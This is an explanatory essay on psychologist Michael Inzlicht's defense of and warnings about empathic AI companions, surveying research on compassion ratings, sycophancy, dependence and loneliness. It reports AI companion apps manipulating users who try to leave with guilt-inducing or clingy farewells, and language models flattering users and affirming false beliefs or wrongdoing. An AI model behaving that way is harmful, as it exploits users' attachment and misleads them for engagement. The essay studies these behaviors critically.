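# Michael Inzlicht on manipulation, dependence and loneliness from empathic AI companions

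## Inzlicht's qualified defense of empathic AI

Michael Inzlicht is a professor of psychology at the University of Toronto who studies effort, self-control and empathy. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he has both defended chatbots that express empathy and warned about them in journal articles, essays and interviews. He warns of manipulation (using a person's trust or attachment to steer them toward someone else's interests), sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with and praise its users, even when they are wrong or acting badly) and dependence (reliance on a chatbot that a person finds hard to reduce or that displaces other sources of support). Most of these dangers are downsides of benefits he claims for the technology.

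Inzlicht came to empathy through his work on effort, which he thinks people are willing to exert but, other things being equal, prefer to avoid. In Nuance's *Empathy and AI with Michael Inzlicht*, a May 2025 episode of the Behavioral Design Podcast, he recalled that psychologists in the early 2000s often described empathy as automatic, as when a person sees someone else cry. That did not match his experience as a tired father. With Daryl Cameron, a psychologist at Pennsylvania State University, he spent years running experiments that let people choose between empathizing with strangers and doing something easier. People tended to avoid empathizing, at least when the choice came up repeatedly. If that is right, human empathy is scarce, and those who need it depend on people who get tired and who empathize first with those close to them.

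### The argument of the 2024 article

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argued that a machine might supply some of the empathy that people do not. Inzlicht and Cameron wrote it with the philosopher Jason D'Cruz and the psychologist Paul Bloom, who had earlier written *Against Empathy*. The four had previously disagreed about whether to be for or against empathy.

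They describe empathy as resonating with another person's emotions, taking that person's perspective and generating compassionate concern. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, and people dispute whether such a program could do any of this. The authors therefore use the more neutral term "expression of empathy" for words that convey understanding and care, whether or not the speaker feels anything. Empathic AI is an AI system that produces convincing expressions of empathy. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika was built for this purpose, but people often use ChatGPT as a companion too.

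The argument starts from the claim that expressions of empathy can make people feel cared for and understood, which is good for them. The article treats this claim as fairly secure. Inzlicht was more cautious in the Nuance interview, where he said that psychologists had focused so heavily on people who give empathy that they knew surprisingly little about how it affects those who receive it. He relied instead on research into close relationships, which links feeling supported and understood to well-being.

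Inzlicht and colleagues next argue that AI can produce this feeling. Healthcare professionals who compared answers to medical questions on a Reddit forum rated ChatGPT's bedside manner above that of verified physicians. People disclose more to virtual agents than to other people because they worry less about being judged, and in one experiment they felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that knowing the empathy is simulated need not spoil it, since audiences become attached to television characters they know are fictional. Replika had about two million users when the paper was written, and some regarded their chatbot as a boyfriend or girlfriend.

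The authors conclude from these premises that if AI helps more people feel heard and cared for, human flourishing could increase. They compare AI with ordinary human empathy, which also comes with bias, exploitation and exhaustion. They can set aside whether AI really has empathy because the benefit, as they frame it, depends on what the recipient perceives, so a system that feels nothing could still deliver it. This is a reasonable way to isolate one question, but it assumes that the value of empathy to the recipient lies in perceiving it, and critics reject that assumption.

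Inzlicht and his coauthors gave ChatGPT prompts inspired by classic psychology experiments and report four differences from people. ChatGPT did not share people's tendency to avoid empathizing with strangers. Its expressions of empathy did not decline, whereas people grow reluctant to empathize as they tire. It responded equally to different groups, while people empathize more readily with members of their own ethnic, racial or religious group. Finally, people will bend the rules of fairness in favor of someone they empathize with, but ChatGPT declined to, citing norms of fairness.

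These were informal tests of a 2023 model, and several generations of models have appeared since. The article gives no numbers for them, and the human side of each contrast comes from older published experiments, not from people who answered the same prompts. The tests are a record of what impressed four researchers at the time. It is unsurprising that software does not tire, but the claim that it is even-handed between groups is an empirical one that would need fresh testing with each new model.

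### A test with outside raters

Inzlicht's laboratory followed with a proper experiment. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four preregistered studies with 556 participants in all, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of personal experiences, five happy and five unhappy. For each account, participants read one reply by a human and one by a version of GPT-4, scored both for compassion on a five-point scale, and chose the better reply. (The fourth study used six of the ten accounts.)

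The researchers tried to find people who would compare well with the AI. For the first two studies, they asked ten people from an online research panel to reply to every account, had seven members of the research team rank the writers, and kept the best five. For the other two, they recruited five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, which train people to answer crisis calls.

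| Study | Raters | Human writers | Did raters know the source? | Mean compassion, AI and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Selected laypeople | No | 4.08 and 3.50 |
| 2 | 197 | Selected laypeople | About half did | 4.06 and 3.60 |
| 3 | 247 | Crisis-line volunteers | About half did | 4.08 and 3.47 |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 3.91 and 3.41 |

Telling raters which replies came from the AI cut its lead by more than half but did not eliminate it. In the second study, the AI led by 0.65 points among raters who did not know the source and by 0.27 among those who did. Against the crisis volunteers, its lead fell from 0.83 to 0.38. When raters in the third study had to choose between replies, they picked the AI's 74% of the time without labels and 62% of the time with them. The University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, a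 news story about the research, says that the preference "shifted" once participants learned the source, though it shrank rather than reversed.

The fourth study examined why the AI did so well. Raters judged how far each reply showed understanding, validation and caring, which relationship researchers together call responsiveness. The AI scored higher on all three. The gap was widest on caring (3.24 against 2.69), perhaps surprisingly, since its replies were labeled as AI-written. Responsiveness statistically accounted for part of the AI's lead in compassion. Across all four studies, that lead was larger for unhappy accounts than for happy ones.

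This result is weaker evidence about expert humans than the paper's title suggests. Five volunteers represent all experts, and their training is for telephone calls, where tone of voice and the next question matter a great deal. In a supplementary comparison, Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that raters considered the selected laypeople no less compassionate than the crisis volunteers. Crisis training gave no visible advantage on this written task, so the AI's better performance on it is only weak evidence that it would outperform the volunteers at their job.

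A larger difficulty is that everyone who scored replies in these four studies was a third-party rater, an outsider who judges the exchange. The studies had no recipients, the people being offered empathy, because the researchers wrote the accounts themselves. Third-party raters can judge which of two texts better displays compassion. But they have no distress for the reply to relieve, and they cannot tell whether it misreads the situation, because no situation exists beyond the paragraph on the screen. Separate measurements are needed to show whether a reply makes a distressed person feel better, and whether such replies still do so in the third month of daily conversations.

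Inzlicht and his coauthors knew this from the start. In a box in the 2024 article, they warn that highly proficient expressions of empathy "could still leave receivers cold" and ask for research that begins with recipients. The 2025 paper lists its reliance on outside raters as its first limitation and notes that research so far had used only brief interactions. An earlier version had a bolder title, *The Kindness Machine: AI Outperforms Expert Humans in Expressing Compassion*. The published title, which includes the words "third-party evaluators perceive," is more accurate. Some studies have used real recipients. *Do people want empathy from AI?* reports that people mostly choose human empathy, but feel more heard by the AI when they do choose it.

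### Perry's objection and Inzlicht's reply

Anat Perry, a psychologist and neuroscientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, holds that even if recipients do feel heard, something essential would still be missing. She made the argument in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), and Inzlicht summarizes it in his newsletter essay *The Anti-Anti Approach* (2024). Perry argues that an AI can produce words that seem empathic, but it is not conscious and so has no feelings to share. She adds that people are biased, tired and busy, so a person who does offer empathy makes the recipient feel special. Her argument draws on the research that made Inzlicht known in this field, citing a paper he wrote with Cameron.

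The part of the objection about feeling depends on a view of machine consciousness, but the part about effort does not. Perry has since developed the point about effort into a theory of what empathy is for. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she proposes that genuine human empathy updates the recipient's expectations about closeness and future commitment. A friend who stays on the phone past midnight provides comfort and also evidence that the friend will probably help next month, because someone indifferent would have hung up. When empathy is effortless, automated or outsourced, the recipient learns much less from it, even if the words are identical. In a 2026 conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry described experiments that varied the effort of both storytellers and responders, and reported that perceived human effort strongly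 predicted empathy, trust and support.

This later version is harder to answer than the 2023 one because it is consistent with every result from Inzlicht's laboratory. Raters may well find the chatbot's reply warmer, but on Perry's account warmth is only part of what a recipient gets from a friend's empathy, and a five-point compassion scale does not measure the rest.

Inzlicht's most direct reply, in the May 2025 interview, predates this work and addresses the earlier argument. He admitted he was miffed, because he and Cameron had spent years persuading colleagues that empathy takes effort, and now a critic was making effort its defining feature, which he thought went too far. He also said a machine could make people feel chosen, since engineers could program it to respond warmly to some users and not to others. He cared more about whether people experience the empathy as real, and he thought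 the evidence so far showed that they do. He also complained that critics compare AI with a romantic picture of human empathy, when much everyday empathy is perfunctory and a good therapist may be going through the motions with the last client of the day.

Inzlicht's one piece of new evidence came from research then still in progress. His team instructed chatbots to express one component of empathy at a time, and found that emotion sharing did least to make people feel heard and cared for. Perspective taking and compassion were more effective, to about the same degree. If that holds up, it weakens the argument from feeling, because the component that machines most obviously lack would matter least to recipients.

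The suggestion about selective machines is weaker. A chatbot that pretended to have singled someone out would be faking the signal, and *In praise of empathic AI* itself calls it dishonest and manipulative to deploy empathic AI without transparency. A user who knew the selectivity was a design choice would have little reason to feel chosen. The complaint about romanticizing is fair, but tired or insincere human empathy does not count against Perry's theory, which predicts that recipients will discount empathy that looks effortless, whoever offers it. Inzlicht concedes part of her case. Speaking for himself and not as devil's advocate, he said in the interview that reality matters and that he would rather have a beer with Bloom than talk to ChatGPT.

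In *The Anti-Anti Approach* (October 2024), Inzlicht admits that the title of the earlier article, *In praise of empathic AI*, was click-bait. He describes the article as "less about being cheerleaders for AI" and more a defense against critiques that he and his coauthors thought were mistaken. The text only partly supports this description. It says "We praise empathic AI," but it gives roughly as much space to dangers, from manipulation to the loss of people's own empathic skills, and ends by calling for investigation. When Inzlicht retold the argument under his own name and the same title in the Fall 2024 issue of *Rotman Management* magazine, he added "On these points" to the start of the sentence praising empathic AI.

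Commenting on the 2025 experiments, Inzlicht told the University of Toronto that chatbots may offer surface-level compassion that people find immediately useful, but will not give the deeper care that gets to the root of a mental disorder. He and Perry, whom he now counts as a friend, reviewed the field with Desmond Ong and Amit Goldenberg in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026). The paper reports that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human language, but that the rating drops when they believe a machine wrote it. It also reports that people still prefer to get empathy from a human, sometimes even when they have to wait for it.

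## Manipulation and flattery by AI companions

Inzlicht has warned, sometimes alone and sometimes with coauthors, about three wrongs that are often all called manipulation. The first is hiding that a companion is a machine. Companies have a reason to do this, because people find a reply less empathic once they believe a machine wrote it. The second is using people's attachment to steer them, which is manipulation in the strict sense. The third is sycophancy, which differs from the other two because it needs no intent. Each wrong calls for separate evidence, because a remedy for one can leave the others in place. A chatbot that discloses it is a machine, for example, can still plead with its user to stay.

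### Hiding the machine

Inzlicht and colleagues object most firmly to concealment. They write that users deserve to know that the empathy comes from a source that, by most intuitions, has no real emotions, and that it is unethical for a technology to depend on "human naivete" to work. Their defense of empathic AI depends on disclosure, because comfort that vanished when people learned the truth would rest on deception. In their own trials, ChatGPT used words suggesting that it shared their feelings, but also stated that it could not share feelings as humans do. They wondered how much such disclaimers matter.

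At a University of Toronto panel on AI companionship in September 2025, Inzlicht said that people had never before interacted with a thing that talks back, so of course they would see it as real, and that AI can be dangerous for this reason (Demanuele, 2025, *AI in the friend zone*). Anastasia Kuzminykh, who studies human-computer interaction at Toronto, told the same audience that people attribute emotions and thoughts to objects "mindlessly." If she is right, a label can correct someone's belief about what a chatbot is without changing how they respond to it.

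Another panelist, Jocelyn Maclure of McGill University, took the stricter position that people should always describe AI systems as tools, because a genuine relationship requires two conscious moral agents who recognize each other as worthy of concern. On that view, the word "companion" is misleading even with a disclaimer. Inzlicht granted that AI has no consciousness or emotions and so cannot be empathic, but returned to his argument that its words can still help people. That argument does not address the worry that people will treat the AI as a friend.

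### From disclosure to influence

The 2024 article covers manipulation in two sentences. Inzlicht and his coauthors write that expressions of empathy might incline people to prioritize the AI's "interests or those of its creators," and that empathic AIs might then manipulate people into working against their own best interests. They do not explain what interests a system without feelings would have, so its creators are the more plausible beneficiaries.

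In January 2025, Inzlicht said he worried that the corporations in control of chatbots have an "unprecedented power to influence people en masse" (Hill, 2025, *She Is in Love With ChatGPT*, New York Times). He added that it "could be used as a tool for manipulation," but did not accuse any company of using it that way.

Neither statement sets out the reasoning in full, but the argument seems to run as follows:

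1. People tell chatbots things that they would not tell another person.
2. Their disclosures, and the attachment that grows with them, give the chatbot influence over them.
3. A company controls how the chatbot responds.
4. The company earns more when people keep using it.

If all this is true, companies have the means and a motive to use people's attachment against them. In Hill's article, Inzlicht asserts the claim about disclosure and includes company control in his warning. The claim about profit comes from Giada Pistilli, the principal ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, who told Hill that the people behind the machines want to keep users engaged because engagement generates revenue. Neither the 2024 article nor Inzlicht's remarks to Hill mention profit.

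Inzlicht's warning doesn't depend on a profit motive, since anyone who controlled a popular chatbot and wanted to shift public opinion could use the same influence. But a profit motive would make abuse much more likely, and companion apps make money from attachment through advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. The woman Hill profiles, who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT persona, moved from a free account to a $200-a-month plan.

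The weakest part of the argument is the claim that disclosure and attachment create influence over users. A user's secrets aid persuasion only if the system uses them, and someone can be very fond of a chatbot without doing what it suggests.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The most direct test of steering concerns the moment when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations with Flourish, a wellness app, and 23.2% with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In the most engaged conversations, the rate passed 50%. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that a user is about to leave.

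The researchers then audited six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads? | Sold premium add-ons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
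| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and its result shows that a companion app need not behave this way. The profit motive could explain the difference between Flourish and the other five, but it fits Chai less well, because Chai carried ads and still had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. One exception is also too few to show why the other apps differ from it.

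The average depends on a broad definition of manipulation. The most common type, about a third of the manipulative replies, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, but a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned, or described physically holding the user back. Counting only those two types would lower the rate to at most 13% of farewells, which is still high for conversations only four exchanges long.

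The audit also does not establish that anyone intended to manipulate users. Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters, so some of the clingy replies may come from what those users wrote. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies come from developers' instructions or from training, and whether designers know how common they are.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion running on GPT-4, send a farewell and receive one of six replies. When the companion replied with a neutral goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.60. The paper's headline claim, that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times, comes from this contrast, though people stayed only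 82 seconds longer on average.

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The least effective, a plea that began "I exist solely for you," kept them there for 42 seconds. The participants' ratings suggested that they stayed out of curiosity and anger, with no sign that enjoyment was a reason. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave, and that many were being polite.

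These results support Inzlicht's warning less directly than they seem to, because attachment played no visible part in them. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, neither of which is long enough to form much of a bond. The experiments show that a well-timed reply can keep a near stranger in the chat for a minute or so, but not that months of confiding make a person easier to influence, or that a companion could influence what its users buy or how they vote. The effect might be larger in a long relationship, where users may feel guiltier about leaving, but nobody in these studies had one.

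Some of these tactics may drive users away. In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving the same replies from an app. A reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale. The "one more thing" reply did not significantly change that intention, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would drop the cruder replies but keep the "one more thing" reply, which was the most effective.

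### Flattery that nobody planned

In an August 2025 newsletter essay, *What Worries Me About AI and What Doesn't*, Inzlicht (2025) divides fears about AI into two that people can safely ignore and two that trouble him. On sycophancy, he asks who would want a companion who never pushes back, since people crave genuine engagement. His serious concern is the use of sycophantic AI in therapy. A therapist sometimes has to tell clients what they do not want to hear, and a client in distress would struggle to notice when this stops happening.

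Chatbots are sycophantic partly because developers train them in part on human ratings, and people tend to rate answers they like highly. Warmth may be another cause. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers, including questions about medicine and common misconceptions.

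The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, such as by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

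Retraining of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the added errors. The warm models mostly kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability, and refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer's routine tests could miss the problem.

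This is strong evidence that sycophancy can arise without intent, because the researchers had explicitly asked for the facts to stay the same. It also complicates Inzlicht's case for these systems, since he values their warmth. It is less certain how far the finding applies to current products, because all five models date from 2024 and commercial developers use more elaborate training. When Ibrahim and colleagues only instructed models to be warm, the effect was smaller and less consistent. Most of their questions also had factual answers, whereas people tend to talk to companions about their quarrels and worries.

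In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable conduct. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

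In their 2024 article, Inzlicht and colleagues warn that unconditional empathy could validate someone's desire to exploit people close to them. Suppose a man has been living on his sister's savings and asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to ask her for more. A good reply could acknowledge his fear about money without approving of the plan, which is roughly what the article means by saying that empathy needs "moral discernment." A sycophantic reply would tell him that family should support each other. He would feel understood, so the exchange would count as beneficial by the article's standard, which is how the recipient perceives it. The harm would fall on his sister, whom the chatbot knows only through his account. Inzlicht and colleagues recognize this harm, but measuring whether the recipient feels heard would not detect it. They also found informally that ChatGPT cited norms of fairness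 when they tempted it to favor someone, but this is little reassurance given the 51% figure.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how flattery affects the person who receives it. In a live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts, up to 62% and 28% respectively. The researchers recorded intentions after a single conversation and did not follow up to see who apologized. They also had no comparison group that received no advice, so some of the gap may come from the less agreeable model's criticism making people humbler.

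Telling participants that an AI had written the reply did not significantly change the effect, so disclosure does not protect people from an AI's flattery. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral also made no significant difference. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model for warmth makes it more likely to agree with the user. The two findings are compatible, because warmth can make a model agree more often without making its agreement more persuasive.

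The participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. Inzlicht asks who wants a companion that never pushes back, and the unwelcome answer is that these participants seemed to. The finding also connects sycophancy to the profit motive, because a company that judges its chatbot by how often people return will tend to select for flattery, even if no one there decides to flatter users.

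### Bad friends and big companies

Inzlicht and colleagues reply to all of these dangers in part by saying that human empathy also comes with bias and exploitation. This is fair, since some participants in the first farewell experiment later wrote on Reddit that the chatbot reminded them of possessive former partners and friends. Bloom, one of the 2024 coauthors, makes a similar point about therapists in Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend*. He considers it an empirical question whether chatbots are more dangerous than human therapists, and he argues that rare disasters call for weighing harms against benefits before anyone shuts the technology down.

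For a single reply, the evidence supports comparing AI flattery with human flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that a flattering reply swayed participants who were told a person had written it about as much as those who thought it came from an AI. But AI flattery differs in how much is available and who controls it. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025), which argues that companion apps exploit loneliness, notes that services such as Replika and Character.ai report millions of users.

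A manipulative friend influences a few people, who may have other friends to warn them. A company could test six farewell messages on random groups of users, much as De Freitas and colleagues did, and give everyone the one that keeps people talking longest. Each user would see only a friendly message. Even the weakest manipulative reply in that experiment added about 26 seconds to a conversation, or about 7,000 hours over a million farewells. A bias in a popular model also reaches everyone who uses it, whereas the prejudices of different friends may offset each other.

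Central control also makes mistakes easier to fix. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's personality after concern that the chatbot had become too sycophantic, and the correction reached all of its users. No one could correct the behavior of millions of bad friends in the same way. But such a fix depends on a company being willing to remove something its users like, and participants in the experiments published in *Science* preferred the flattering model.

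## Dependence, loneliness and weaker human relationships

An AI companion that never manipulated or flattered anyone could still do harm just by being easier to be with than a person. Inzlicht has raised this concern, which covers four separate worries, in two papers and two interviews since 2024.

### Four mechanisms

In the 2024 article, Inzlicht and colleagues warned that people might habituate to AI's "indefatigable empathy" and that a friend's conditional, restrained empathy would then look worse by comparison. They thought this could eventually deepen the isolation and depression that they hoped AI would relieve. Inzlicht told Hill in January 2025 that it would be a real problem if we "downgrade our real friendships" and end up lonelier.

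In *Against frictionless AI* (2026), University of Toronto psychologist Emily Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht describe loneliness as a signal, like hunger or pain, that a person's relationships need attention. An AI companion that soothes loneliness may also remove the push to call a friend or accept an invitation. The three also worry that easy companionship could crowd out friends and partners who disagree with people and show them where they have gone wrong.

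The 2024 article also describes outsourcing, which concerns people who give empathy. If they let AI do the hard work of expressing concern, they may become less able or willing to do it themselves, much as heavy use of GPS might weaken someone's sense of direction. This could happen to someone who has no AI companion but asks ChatGPT to write every condolence note. But according to the article, AI might also improve people's empathy if they use it to offset their own biases.

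Inzlicht and his coauthors do not turn these ideas into formal predictions, but the ideas imply different ones.

| Mechanism | Loneliness | Contact with people | Distinctive sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Rises | May not change at first | Users find the same friends less caring |
| Lost signal | Falls | Falls afterward | Users who get the most relief reach out least |
| Crowding out | Could go either way | Falls | Users hear less disagreement |
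| Outsourcing | No direct effect | May not change | Users get worse at comforting others unaided |

Measuring loneliness alone therefore cannot settle the matter, because a fall in loneliness would be evidence against habituation, but the lost-signal argument assumes that such a fall occurs.

### Loneliness as useful pain

Bloom (2025) had made the argument about loneliness seven months earlier in a New Yorker essay, *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*. He calls loneliness a form of corrective feedback, drawing on the neuroscientist John Cacioppo's account of it as a biological signal. Loneliness gives someone whose friends have drifted away a reason to ask what is driving them off and to try harder with them. Bloom compares it to boredom, which pushed people to find something better to do until phones made it rare. He says he is not a catastrophist, because many people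 will abstain from AI companions and others can ask theirs for more pushback.

The argument works only if lonely people can act on the signal and find company. Bloom makes an exception for those who cannot, especially among the elderly and the cognitively impaired, but the difficulty seems to affect more people than that. He reports that roughly half of Americans over sixty say they feel lonely. In his May 2025 interview with Nuance, Inzlicht cited a figure of 12% for American adults who have no friends. These numbers would be hard to explain if loneliness reliably drove people to find company. The argument is more convincing for short spells of loneliness, such as the first months in a new city, than for loneliness that has lasted for years without leading people to find company.

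### The case for friction

Zohar and colleagues discuss loneliness as part of a broader argument for friction, which they define as difficulty in pursuing a goal, often with frustration and corrective feedback. They begin with intellectual work, where people who struggle to retrieve and reorganize information understand it better and remember it longer. People also value what they have worked for, and even a pointless task feels more purposeful when it is harder.

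These benefits have a limit, and the authors draw the relationship between friction and benefit as an inverted U. Very low friction teaches people little, a moderate amount supports learning, meaning and motivation, and too much overwhelms them. They contrast a hiker who climbs to a summit with people who take a chairlift there. AI is appealing because it removes overwhelming friction, but it may remove moderate friction as well.

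The paper also describes a cycle of growing reliance. When AI takes over the effort in some area of life, people lose the motivation that comes from making that effort. They then depend on AI more, which weakens their motivation further. The authors say this might well happen, but they cite no study that has followed people through the whole cycle.

The evidence they cite for the curve, which includes work Inzlicht coauthored, concerns effort and meaning in tasks. Applying it to relationships is an analogy, which has some appeal because two friends who get through a quarrel may trust each other more afterward. But difficulty in a friendship can also mean that the friend is unkind, and the paper gives no way to tell how much difficulty is too much. A companion is also only one part of someone's social life. A man who argues with his wife and also chats with ChatGPT still has friction in his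 life. The argument from friction therefore applies only if the chatbot crowds out difficult relationships.

Zohar and colleagues ask whether their argument would also count against washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers, which save effort too. They answer that AI targets intellectual and creative work rather than the physical or clerical chores earlier devices took over. They add that AI removes beneficial friction, whereas a washing machine removes only tedium.

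Both answers are about work, and only the one about beneficial friction also applies to AI companions. Applying it requires specifying which social difficulties are beneficial. Waiting three days for a friend to reply to a message is mostly tedious. Criticism of one's bad behavior from that friend is useful, but a less sycophantic chatbot could provide some of that too.

### Tireless empathy as a benefit and a hazard

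Inzlicht and Bloom co-wrote both papers, which seem to conflict. In 2024 they praised AI because its expressions of empathy did not decline with fatigue, which could make them more reliable for recipients. In 2026 they treated this ease as seductive and valued friends partly because friends require people "to show up when it's inconvenient."

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the 2024 article already included the warning about habituation. The two papers also make different comparisons. A tireless reply may be better than a weary one on a given evening, but a person's life may still be worse if such replies have replaced most friendships. In the May 2025 interview, Inzlicht compared the choice to one about food, saying he would not want anyone to live on junk food but would rather people ate chips for the rest of their lives than starved. He agreed with his hosts that over-reliance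 was a real danger, called current chatbots too agreeable, and said that AI probably shouldn't meet all of a person's needs all the time. He imagined future companions with distinct personalities, which would not like every user and might break up with some.

The later paper does make a concession, though, because if inconvenience and effort help make friendships valuable, human exhaustion is not simply a defect that AI avoids. That brings Inzlicht closer to Perry, who he had thought overemphasized effort. But Perry is interested in what the recipient learns from effort, while Zohar and colleagues are interested in how it changes the people who make it.

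### Ayrin and Leo

Ayrin, the woman in Hill's article who fell in love with a ChatGPT persona, is a hard case because she was not isolated. She was married, outgoing and quick to make friends in the country where she had moved to study nursing. She still spent more than 20 hours a week with the persona, Leo, and 56 hours in one week. ChatGPT could remember only about a week of conversation, and each time a version of Leo ended, she grieved as if after a breakup, stayed away for a few days and then started again. She was on version 20 when Hill wrote about her.

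The lost-signal argument does not fit her well, unless she was missing her husband, who was thousands of miles away. The crowding-out argument fits better, but only partly, because she kept seeing friends and joined an art group. Still, she worried that she was investing her emotional resources in ChatGPT instead of her marriage, and she hid from her husband how much she was spending on it.

Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times follow-up, reports that Leo became more sycophantic in January 2025. Ayrin disliked this because she had valued Leo for sometimes telling her she was wrong. Meanwhile, she grew closer to people she had met through a Reddit community she had founded for users with AI partners. By the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT, and in June she canceled her subscription. She had fallen for a man from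 the group, who also had an AI partner, and she asked her husband for a divorce.

Her reliance on Leo was therefore reversible, and it led her to new friends. It ended partly because the chatbot stopped pushing back, which supports Inzlicht's doubt that people want a companion who never pushes back. The reporting doesn't establish whether Leo contributed to the divorce. Her new partner is almost as available as Leo was, and one of their calls lasted more than 300 hours. That could be because she got used to constant company, or just because they are in love and live in different countries.

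### Relief from loneliness

AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured people's loneliness before and after a session and found that talking to an AI companion reduced it about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's conversational skill did, which supports the premise of Inzlicht's 2024 defense of empathic AI. People also underestimated how much the companion would help.

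In a further experiment, loneliness fell consistently over a week of use. The abstract of a later version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* more cautiously describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use." These results show that AI companions relieve loneliness, as the lost-signal argument assumes, but not that relieved users then make less effort to see people.

Chatting with an AI companion may also relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it over time. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry each day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person were less lonely afterward, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger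 Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. If its relief wears off this quickly, a companion could suppress loneliness only for someone who opened the app whenever the feeling returned.

### A month with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations.

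On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so a holiday or the change of season could have caused these changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is correlational because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. People who were having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more.

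The random assignment allows some causal comparisons, but they are imperfect because the analysis adjusts for time spent, which the assigned condition affected. People in the personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those in the open-ended ones. People who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage faded with heavy use.

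Participants in the trial averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes. Ayrin averaged nearly three hours a day, or 20 hours a week, so the trial provides little evidence about people like her.

### From drafting emails to confiding

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that most emotional reliance on AI begins when people are using it for something else, rather than when lonely people look for a companion. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague it is addressed to and get a warm reply. The next time something goes wrong, the chatbot seems a natural place to turn. They cite a national survey in which about 25% of American users said they had turned to AI for emotional support.

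Their main evidence comes from the same four-week trial. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Change in preference for humans | Change in preference for AI |
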